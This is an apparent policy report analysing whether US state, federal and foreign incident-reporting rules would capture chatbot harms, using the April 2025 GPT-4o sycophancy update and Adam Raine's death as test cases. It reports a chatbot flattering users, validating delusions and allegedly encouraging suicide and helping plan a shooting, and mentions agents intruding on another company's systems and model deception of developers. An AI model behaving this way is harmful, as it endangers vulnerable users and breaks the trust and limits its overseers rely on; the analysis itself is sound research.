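A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, so a teenager telling ChatGPT that he intends to end his life does not trigger it.

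Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. A bereaved family filing a report would have to explain why the death met the definition.

All of this applies only to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and it is unclear whether GPT-4o reached it. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to.

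### Testing the definition on the April update and on one death

Suppose that SB 53 had been in force in April 2025 and that GPT-4o was a frontier model. The table applies each part of the definition to the update and to the death of Adam Raine, as his parents describe it.

| Part of the definition | April 2025 update | Adam Raine's death |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI changed its own model | No allegation of theft or tampering |
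| Catastrophic risk | No known harm on this scale, and flattery is not a listed act | One death, and no listed act |
| Loss of control | OpenAI withdrew the update within days | OpenAI could still change or withdraw the model |
| Deception | The model flattered users, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI | No allegation that the model deceived OpenAI |

Loss of control comes closest to covering these incidents, because one death is enough and the statute doesn't define the phrase. A family's lawyer could argue that OpenAI had lost control of a model whose safeguards weakened in long conversations, since the company had trained it to behave differently. But people who work on AI safety usually mean something more drastic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that people can't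 reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. OpenAI was able to correct GPT-4o, and replaced the April version in about a day. The lawyer might reply that "reliably" is a demanding standard, but a court would probably interpret "loss of control" narrowly because the law is mainly about catastrophes.

Even if that argument worked, it would apply only where someone died or suffered bodily injury. A psychotic episode without bodily injury would probably still not be reportable.

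The rule on deception is the only one that doesn't require harm or a security breach, so it could give the state an early warning. But it applies only when a model deceives its developer, and a sycophantic model misleads its users. There is no evidence that GPT-4o concealed anything from OpenAI when the company tested the April update.

Four of the November 2025 suits allege that ChatGPT broke California's law against encouraging suicide, but that crime is not among those listed under catastrophic risk. A lawyer would have to argue that a person who sent the same messages would be guilty of murder, which is much harder to prove. Even if that argument succeeded, one death would be far below the threshold.

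SB 53 has no exception for faults that a developer already knew about. A risk must be foreseeable to count as catastrophic under the law, so prior knowledge would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any general restrictions. The report doesn't have to mention known limitations such as sycophancy.

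### Could many deaths count as one incident?

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people applies to "a single incident", but neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines "incident", as Sidhu and colleagues noted.

An incident could plausibly mean either the release of a faulty version or what the model did on a particular occasion. Under the first reading, everyone harmed by that version counts towards the total. This suits the April update, which was one decision with a clear start and end. Under the second, each conversation is a separate incident and will rarely lead to more than one death.

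The second reading fits the text better, because the statute describes a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the three listed things. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) likewise found nothing in SB 53 that would let a developer or regulator combine related incidents. The paper contrasts SB 53 with the EU's rules for financial firms, which require a firm to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

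The known cases would not reach the threshold on either reading. The New York Times' count included only nine hospitalisations and three deaths, not all linked to one version of ChatGPT. The true number may be much higher. A 1% rise in risk would mean 720 extra deaths a year, which would pass 50 in about 26 days. But nobody could say which deaths to count, and no single conversation would have caused more than a few of them.

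SB 53's list of acts is a bigger obstacle than its threshold of 50 people. Even if a model had contributed to 500 suicides by agreeing with people in despair, and a court added those deaths together, they would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The model would not have helped to build a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control. Lowering the threshold to one person would make no difference unless legislators also changed the list.

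### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that focused on "critical harm". An earlier text published by the New York State Senate defines this as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A reportable "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A developer might therefore have had to report a warning sign before anyone was hurt, but only if it pointed to harm on that scale. One suicide would be weak evidence of such a risk. OpenAI's discovery that its safeguards weakened in long conversations might be better evidence, because so many people use ChatGPT, although legislators probably did not have this kind of harm in mind.

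Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, negotiated a compromise that replaced much of the text with California's. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word.

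Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, as does the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), from that May, contains the same four kinds of incident. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept the 72-hour deadline and both recipients.

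| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief (May 2026 text) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
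| First anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 (May 2026 text) |

The shorter deadlines matter only if an incident is reportable. All three states exempt individual reports from public-records requests, so families and researchers would see at most an annual summary.

Illinois adds two provisions that could matter later. Its attorney general receives every report, and attorneys general elsewhere have already sued OpenAI over harm to chatbot users. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits. Under the May text, these begin in 2028, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. But the auditors would check whether a company had followed its own plan for catastrophic risks and the law's disclosure rules, so they would have no particular reason to count how often its chatbot had validated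 a delusion.

New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department might be able to ask for more information about chatbots, but it would probably struggle to classify a suicide as a critical safety incident without new legislation.

### The case for a narrow law, and the critics' reply

SB 53's drafters had political reasons to keep it narrow. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and then asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 is an attempt to put this advice into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "much narrower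 than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

Lawmakers also had policy reasons for keeping SB 53 narrow. The law's opening findings say the legislature wanted to learn quickly about dangers from advanced capabilities without burdening smaller companies. Bommasani and colleagues had also advised the state in June 2025 to start with a narrow set of harms, to avoid too many trivial reports. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal intent, an emergency office could easily miss a report about stolen model weights. California also has a separate law on companion chatbots, so SB 53 didn't have to cover every harm from AI.

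But this argument against reporting every user in distress is much weaker against reporting deaths. "A death to which the model probably contributed" is also a tight definition and would produce far fewer reports. The EU's Code of Practice already has a similar reporting trigger.

SB 53 also requires developers to report only the dangers that the legislature listed, so it loses much of the benefit of learning about unforeseen ones. The experts recommended a narrow scope as a starting point, but SB 53 has no obvious process for widening it. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it isn't required to review the definition of "critical safety incident". In New York, by contrast, the new office's annual report must include any changes to the law that the office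 recommends.

Gomez and colleagues give the most detailed argument that these laws miss psychological harm. They wrote rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. The rules worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. In the chatbot case, each conversation fell below the threshold, and the case was escalated only after conversations with a shared cause were grouped together. Gomez and colleagues call such harm a "standing condition" because it continues at a low level across a large population and has no clear beginning or end. They argue that laws written for separate events will overlook it.

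Their experiment is weaker than their legal argument. They chose the ten cases and judged the results against their own view of what deserved attention. They report in one place that the grouped conversations passed their severity test, which requires level 4 out of 5, and in another that the same case reached only level 3 in any single category of harm. They also treat OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania as harm that is already occurring, but the estimate includes people in distress whatever the cause. None of this affects their point about SB 53, which anyone can check against the statute.

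They also acknowledge that if a harm never stops, a rule triggered by its presence would always apply and give regulators no new information, which supports the drafters. Gomez and colleagues would instead require a report when the harm's rate, severity or distribution changed abnormally. That rule might have covered the April update, but only if OpenAI had known the normal rate, and its investigators weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

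California could collect those figures through periodic reports. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The legislature could require similar summaries of harm to users, but it would first have to decide what developers should count.

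After its agents intruded on Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI published an incident report and paused some of its training, and outside organisations investigated. By contrast, OpenAI's only public accounts of the April 2025 update were two posts on its website. It is hard to establish whether OpenAI reported the intrusion to California, because SB 53 keeps such reports out of public records. The company may not have had to report it, since loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

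### Do other countries require reports?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how many jurisdictions address AI incident reporting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May, only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged AI-specific incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues counted 27 "operative provisions" on reporting serious incidents in twenty jurisdictions by the end of July. Their count excludes the United States and China because they studied only "middle powers", places with some influence over AI but no developer of the most capable models.

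Most of the difference comes from what Schwab and colleagues counted. Their 27 provisions include five from the EU itself. They also include recommendations, bills that haven't passed, and duties on organisations that merely use AI. Only nine of the 27 are addressed to the companies that provide AI models or systems:

| Provisions addressed to providers | Number |
|---|---|
| EU law, binding and in force | 3 |
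| EU guidance on those laws | 2 |
| British and Australian documents that recommend reporting procedures but set no trigger | 2 |
| A Brazilian bill that has not passed | 2 |

Outside the EU and the American states, neither paper identifies a binding duty on model developers, so Mengesha and colleagues are right on the point that matters most for chatbots. But their wording is too strong, because Brazil's courts must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. That requirement is specific to AI, although it applies only within the judiciary. Some governments also encourage reporting. Under South Korea's voluntary guidelines, for example, financial companies should report AI incidents that could develop into a systemic risk.

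A user's psychosis or suicide would be serious enough to count under these provisions, because Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which includes death and serious harm to health. But the duty to report falls on organizations such as Korean banks and Brazilian courts. A Korean bank would have no reason to know about a customer's conversations with ChatGPT, and a Brazilian court would report only on its own use of AI.

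Outside the EU, the only binding rules that Schwab and colleagues found to apply to private companies are India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries. These require an intermediary to report material involving an offence if another statute already makes that offence reportable. They might cover a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, but only if its operator counted as an intermediary and another law required people to report that offence. The Brazilian bill is more promising because it would apply to providers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years and would leave a regulator to set the reporting deadline.

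Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no duty at all. Where duties exist, 19 of the 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report.

Schwab and colleagues also found that none of these provisions requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. If OpenAI and Google each reported the suicide of one of its users, no authority in the twenty jurisdictions would have to compare the reports and look for a shared cause.

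## Did chatbot laws, regulators or attorneys general ask for reports?

The main American chatbot laws require companies to help users in crisis, but to report very little about what the chatbot told those users. From July 2027, California will receive a yearly count of referrals to crisis services. A newer California law requires a company that knows of certain child deaths to tell a parent and keep the conversations, but not to tell the state. Federal rules on reporting harm from medical devices and consumer products probably don't apply to ChatGPT. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories sent the companies a non-binding letter asking for something closer to incident reporting.

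### California's yearly count of referrals

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, two weeks after he signed SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple conversations. This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. For this reason, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *AB 1988* (2026), treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots.

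OpenAI might still dispute that SB 243 covers ChatGPT. The law regulates "platforms", which the committee took to mean services that offer several chatbots, although the statute doesn't specify a number.

Under SB 243, a company can't let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a hotline or a similar service. From July 2027 it must also report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on:

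- how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from engaging with users about suicidal thoughts or actions

The report may include only these items, so a company couldn't use it to disclose a death or the number of harmful answers. The office must post data from the reports online, which will at least let the public see the reported counts.

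A count of referrals is weak evidence of how well a chatbot behaved.

| Company | Conversations with suicidal statements | Share that received a referral | Referrals reported | Conversations without a referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 90% | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 100% | 500,000 | 0 |

B and C would report the same number, although B missed half of its users in crisis and C missed none. A would report the highest number and might look the most dangerous. The office would need the second column to tell the three apart, but SB 243 doesn't require it. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could therefore count quite differently.

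A count of crisis referrals would leave out the rest of the conversation, even if the chatbot made a referral every time it should. OpenAI told the court in the Raine case that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If SB 243's reporting duty had been in force, his conversations might have added more than 100 referrals to OpenAI's total. The number would have been the same if he had lived, and the report would not have included what ChatGPT wrote between those referrals.

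The count would also miss delusions that never led to talk of suicide. A yearly total is too coarse to reveal something like the April 2025 update. If a faulty update halved referrals for five days, the year's total would fall by only about 0.7%. The first reports will cover 2026, so they will not include the 2025 cases.

The counts could still be useful over several years. If a company's referrals fell sharply while its audience stayed the same, the office would have a reason to ask why, although SB 243 doesn't require the company to answer.

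### Adam's Law

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law covers chatbots that users under 18 can access, and most of it takes effect in July 2027.

Adam's Law addresses sycophancy more directly than any of the reporting regimes. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving a child "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", claiming to be sentient, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

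The legislature also seems to have had long conversations in mind. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations must be off by default for children. A company can turn it on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only if it has controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. Those controls might include limits on long exchanges. The rule addresses a limitation that OpenAI admitted in August 2025, when it said its safety training could degrade over a long conversation.

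Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot or substantially modify an existing one. A substantial modification includes any update that materially changes how the chatbot performs. The April 2025 update would probably have qualified. OpenAI, which had no release test for sycophancy at the time, would then have had to evaluate the update's potential for severe psychological harm. But the law measures that harm by its effect on "a reasonable child", so a company might argue that it need not consider how flattery affects an unusually vulnerable child.

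The provisions on incidents are weaker. Adam's Law creates two ways to report a problem:

1. Each company must let third parties report incidents involving a risk to children directly to the company.
2. By January 2028, the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to submit complaints about companion chatbots.

Neither requires a company to report anything to the state. A California Senate press release described the bill as requiring an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the attorney general, which could easily be read to mean that companies would have to file reports. The attorney general will hear from families and other users who know about the system, suspect the chatbot and choose to complain. Nearly the same limits apply to who brings a lawsuit, although a complaint costs much less.

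A separate provision applies when a company knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. The company must then tell a parent, if it hasn't already and doing so is practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It doesn't have to tell the attorney general or the Office of Suicide Prevention.

The phrase "based on" is ambiguous. It could mean that the conversations led to the death, in which case a company that denies responsibility could say it knows of no such death. It could also mean that the company learned of the death from the conversations, which will rarely happen because the user can no longer write. On either reading, a company that first heard of a death from a lawsuit could argue that the provision doesn't apply.

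Keeping the conversations is still valuable because families and investigators need them, and users or companies can otherwise delete them. Independent audits may also help. Large companies must have one by January 2029 and every two years thereafter, and must send the attorney general a summary. Auditors will check whether a company followed the law and how it tested its safeguards, but the statute doesn't require them to count harmed children. The attorney general can obtain a full audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

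Earlier drafts of the law would have made more information public. In April 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* described a version with yearly audits and reporting by the attorney general. The signed law requires audits every two years and does not require an annual public report.

Adam's Law also excludes adults. It would not have covered Michael Lines, Christian Madison or Stein-Erik Soelberg unless OpenAI had chosen to give every user the protections meant for children instead of checking ages.

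### Other states, and China

Utah, New York and Maine also passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect that November, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. It doesn't require companies to report to the state. The law's definition of a companion is narrower than California's, covering systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. ChatGPT may not do all of these. When California considered a further bill in 2026, the California Broadband & Video Association complained that California's definition was too broad and suggested using New York's.

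A narrow definition would be hard to defend on the evidence. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that the distinction between "AI companions" and general chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy. The risks come from the underlying model and its design, and most of the known lawsuits are about ChatGPT, a general chatbot.

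State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Washington and Oregon, two of the 16, followed California's general approach of disclosures, crisis protocols and extra protection for minors. An Illinois bill would require companies to report to the attorney general every year. In August, the Virginia commission found that commercial chatbots still lacked independent incident reporting, safety testing and risk assessment. It recommended laws requiring companies to disclose more, because a similar lack of information had delayed action on social media.

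Ten of the new laws contain provisions for minors. The commission partly attributes this focus to a White House executive order that discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety. Legislators therefore had a political reason to leave adults out, although the commission found documented harm to both adults and minors.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly users, would also have had to send the authorities a safety assessment covering how they had identified and handled high-risk users and dealt with complaints. Under the draft, Chinese regulators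 would learn more about how a company handles crises than California will from a count of referrals. But the safety assessment is a periodic report, and a single death would not by itself trigger one.

### The PAUSE Act, and the difference between helping a user and reporting a product

California's proposed PAUSE Act, AB 1988, shows how far a law could go in protecting users without requiring a report on the product. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026. The version that legislators amended in April, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), would have worked as follows:

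1. The company monitors conversations for statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.
2. After the first such statement, the chatbot warns the user and gives the number of a crisis line.
3. After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops replying.
4. An employee or agent of the company reads the statements in context and decides what to do, following the company's published policy.

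The company could resume the conversation, close the account or notify the authorities. The bill didn't specify which.

From 2028, each company would also have reported every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention on the statements it detected, the pauses it imposed and the actions it took. These reports would have been better than SB 243's count because they would have included roughly how many users were in crisis and what the company did in response. But they still would not have included what the chatbot said, so a model could have encouraged a user's despair for weeks without the report showing it.

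Following the bill would have been expensive. By OpenAI's estimates, about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them made a second statement within 72 hours, and each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 500 full-time reviewers worldwide. Californians are a fraction of its users, so the bill would have required far fewer reviewers.

The CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It warned of privacy risks and argued that detailed rules could stop companies from adapting their safety practices as guidance and technology changed. The objection has some merit, because nobody has shown that making a chatbot stop responding is the safest way to treat someone in despair, and a person who feels cut off might move to another service. The bill's sponsor, Didi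 Hirsch Mental Health Services, thought that people in acute distress were relying on tools that couldn't care for them.

The PAUSE Act passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate. On 26 June 2026, the committee cancelled its final hearing at Pellerin's request. This probably ended the bill, since the legislative session closed two months later.

The dispute over warning the police raises the same distinction. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the Assembly committee, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted Canadian police. After the shooting OpenAI found that the attacker had opened another account. Court filings also allege that ChatGPT validated the attacker's violent ideas and helped plan the attack.

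If the allegations are right, OpenAI failed to alert anyone who could have stopped the attacker, and its product separately behaved dangerously. A call to the police might have fixed the first failure but not the second. Banning the account didn't address the model's behavior either. OpenAI treated the conversation as a user breaking the rules, when it might also have been evidence of a fault in the model.

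Alerts carry risks that product reports don't. An alert identifies a person, who may lose their privacy or face armed officers during a crisis. Many alerts will also be mistaken. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm cases to the police in 2025. That reason doesn't apply to a product report, because a regulator can see a model's output and which version produced it without knowing the user's name.

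The table shows what California's measures might have produced after Adam Raine's death if all of them had been in force.

| Measure | What it might have produced | Who would have received it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | More than 100 additional referrals in a yearly total, if OpenAI's figure is right | Office of Suicide Prevention and the public |
| PAUSE Act (not passed) | The suicidal statements OpenAI detected, any pauses and its response | Office of Suicide Prevention |
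| Adam's Law, duty after a death | News of the death, and saved conversations | A parent |
| Adam's Law, complaint system | Whatever the family chose to submit | Attorney general |

The state would have received ChatGPT's answers only if his parents had sent them.

### Why medical-device reporting misses ChatGPT

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has the kind of reporting system that these laws lack. A device manufacturer must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. If ChatGPT had been a medical device, OpenAI would have had to report by about 25 September 2025, even if it had heard nothing before the Raines' lawsuit of 26 August.

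Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent mainly from the maker's claims, though it can also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so it normally falls outside the definition, no matter how many people use it for therapy.

The Virginia commission cites a 2026 survey in which 14% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. In another survey, 35% of psychologists reported that patients had used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. OpenAI surely knows that people use chatbots this way, but knowing about a use is different from promoting a product for it.

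Under the rule, a company that builds a therapy chatbot, tests it in trials and sells it as a treatment for depression must report when it may have contributed to a patient's death. Oddly, the rule doesn't apply to a company whose general chatbot has the same conversation, with less supervision and far more users. The more clearly a company disclaims therapy, the less likely it is to have to file device reports. Adam's Law reinforces this division between therapy and general chatbots by barring a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless its maker designed it for that and the FDA regulates it as a device.

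The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had yet authorised. By coincidence, seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI the same day. The agency asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then versions that people could use without a prescription. They discussed risks such as a chatbot missing suicidal thoughts, and how manufacturers should monitor a device after release. This is close to the problem in the lawsuits, but the meeting concerned products that companies would submit to the FDA as treatments, and it did not make ChatGPT one of them.

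In January 2026 the FDA revised its general wellness guidance, which exempts many low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle from medical device rules. A chatbot marketed for managing stress is more likely to benefit than one marketed for treating depression, so companies have another reason to be careful about what they claim.

Companies probably don't have to report chatbot harms to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). They must tell the CPSC within 24 hours if they learn that a consumer product may have a defect that creates a substantial hazard. That rule could cover a dangerous chatbot before anyone died. But federal law defines a consumer product as an "article", which suggests a physical thing, so software delivered over the internet is unlikely to qualify. A California court could decide that ChatGPT is a product in a lawsuit without settling what the word means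 in the CPSC's statute.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the most direct federal demand for information. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used a power that legally requires companies to answer and lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

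The FTC's orders dealt mainly with children and teenagers. The FTC asked how each company measures, tests for and monitors negative effects before and after releasing a chatbot, and what it does to reduce them. It also asked how companies make money from users' engagement, which could help show whether they have a reason to keep a chatbot agreeable. Good answers could reveal what OpenAI knew about sycophancy and when.

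Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* had suggested more specific questions, including how a company tracks complaints about sycophancy, what internal reports it has on such behaviour and what it did in response. It also suggested asking how the company informed users whose delusions or self-harm its chatbot had encouraged, or why it hadn't. These questions would have suited the GPT-4o case well, because the main dispute about April 2025 is over what OpenAI's staff had reported internally before the launch.

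The FTC's orders are a single request, so they don't set up ongoing incident reporting. If a company learned of a new death after it had answered, the orders alone would not require it to tell the FTC. The FTC published its questions, but the public is unlikely to see the individual answers because the agency usually reports the results of such studies in general terms and protects confidential business information. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its staff report until September 2024. At the same pace, its findings on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

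### What 42 attorneys general demanded

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter came closer than any of the laws to treating sycophancy as an incident. A coalition of 44 attorneys general had already written to the industry in August about child safety, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025).

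The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists everyone involved:

- **Leaders:** Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and West Virginia.
- **Others in the Northeast:** Connecticut, New Hampshire, New York, Rhode Island and Vermont.
- **Midwest:** Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri, North Dakota and Ohio.
- **Others in the South:** Alabama, Arkansas, Delaware, Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Virginia.
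- **West:** Alaska, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah, Washington and Wyoming.
- **District and territories:** American Samoa, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands.
- **Recipients:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity AI and xAI; the larger technology companies Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft; and the companion-chatbot businesses Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Luka and Replika.

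California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, did not sign.

To define the sycophancy they wanted OpenAI to stop, the 42 attorneys general used some of the company's own words. In the copy that the Iowa Attorney General published, the definition includes answers "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI had used the same words in its post of 2 May 2025 to describe what the April update did.

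Their definition of a "delusional output" is much looser, covering anything false or likely to mislead the user, including answers that make the chatbot seem human. Read literally, it includes a wrong date for a battle. Requiring a report on each such output would produce far more reports than anyone could use.

Several of the demands resemble parts of an incident reporting regime:

- **Policies:** companies should have policies and procedures for sycophantic and delusional outputs, and train their staff on them.
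- **Recall:** they should have well-documented recall procedures.
- **Timelines:** they should publish how quickly they will detect and respond to harmful outputs.
- **Notice:** they should "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who were exposed to potentially harmful outputs, in words that MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* quotes from the letter.
- **Audits:** they should allow independent audits that regulators can see.

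The first three and the last of these appear in Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary. Some of the ideas probably came from Georgetown Law (2025), which had recommended a month earlier that companies "develop and publish detection and response timelines" and directly notify users affected by harmful sycophancy. It also proposed a public log of incidents and the company's corrective measures, and a response to high-risk outputs within 24 hours.

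Georgetown modelled its notice on the case of Flo Health, a period-tracking app that the FTC required to tell users it had shared their health data. A company can look up whose data it shared, but OpenAI would have had to search private conversations to find people whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged. It could at least have notified everyone who used GPT-4o during the days the update was live. That would have been easy, but most recipients would have had nothing to worry about, and the notice would have missed anyone harmed by the milder versions before and after the update.

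Notifying users could still help in ways that a confidential report to a regulator can't. A user who learned that a model had been flattering them might reconsider what it had told them, and a relative who saw the notice might ask questions. Someone with a fixed delusion might not be helped, or might see the notice as part of a conspiracy. A company would also worry that each notice would invite a lawsuit.

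The demand for recall procedures fits the April episode best. OpenAI in effect recalled the update, but the earlier version it restored was also sycophantic. A good recall procedure would require a company to check that an earlier version was safe before restoring it.

These demands mainly concern what companies should tell users and the public. They come close to incident reporting because companies would have to detect harmful outputs, respond within a stated time and inform people outside the company. The attorneys general made no exception for behaviour that a company had already acknowledged. They adopted OpenAI's description of its own fault, treating the acknowledgement as a reason to act.

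But the letter imposed no new legal duty. The attorneys general asked companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 and to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They could not fine a company simply for refusing, though they could sue under existing laws. They warned that chatbots might already be breaking laws against encouraging crimes or giving mental-health advice without a licence.

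In their first public responses, OpenAI gave the press a statement and Microsoft declined to comment, according to Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. Any commitments the companies made in meetings with the attorneys general may have stayed private.

Within a year, six of the signatories had sued OpenAI. Florida was one, and the other five (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) were among the eight states that sued in October 2026.

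## How did public incident databases record the cases?

The two main public databases recorded the deaths and lawsuits as incidents, but had no consistent way of recording the chatbot behaviour behind them. Neither seems to have an entry for the April 2025 update. Both rely mainly on news coverage, so their counts reflect what journalists covered more than how often chatbots failed people in distress. Companies have no duty to report to either database.

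### How the two databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public, human-edited archive. It held just over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,460 by mid-2026. Anyone can submit sources, most of which are news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. The contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

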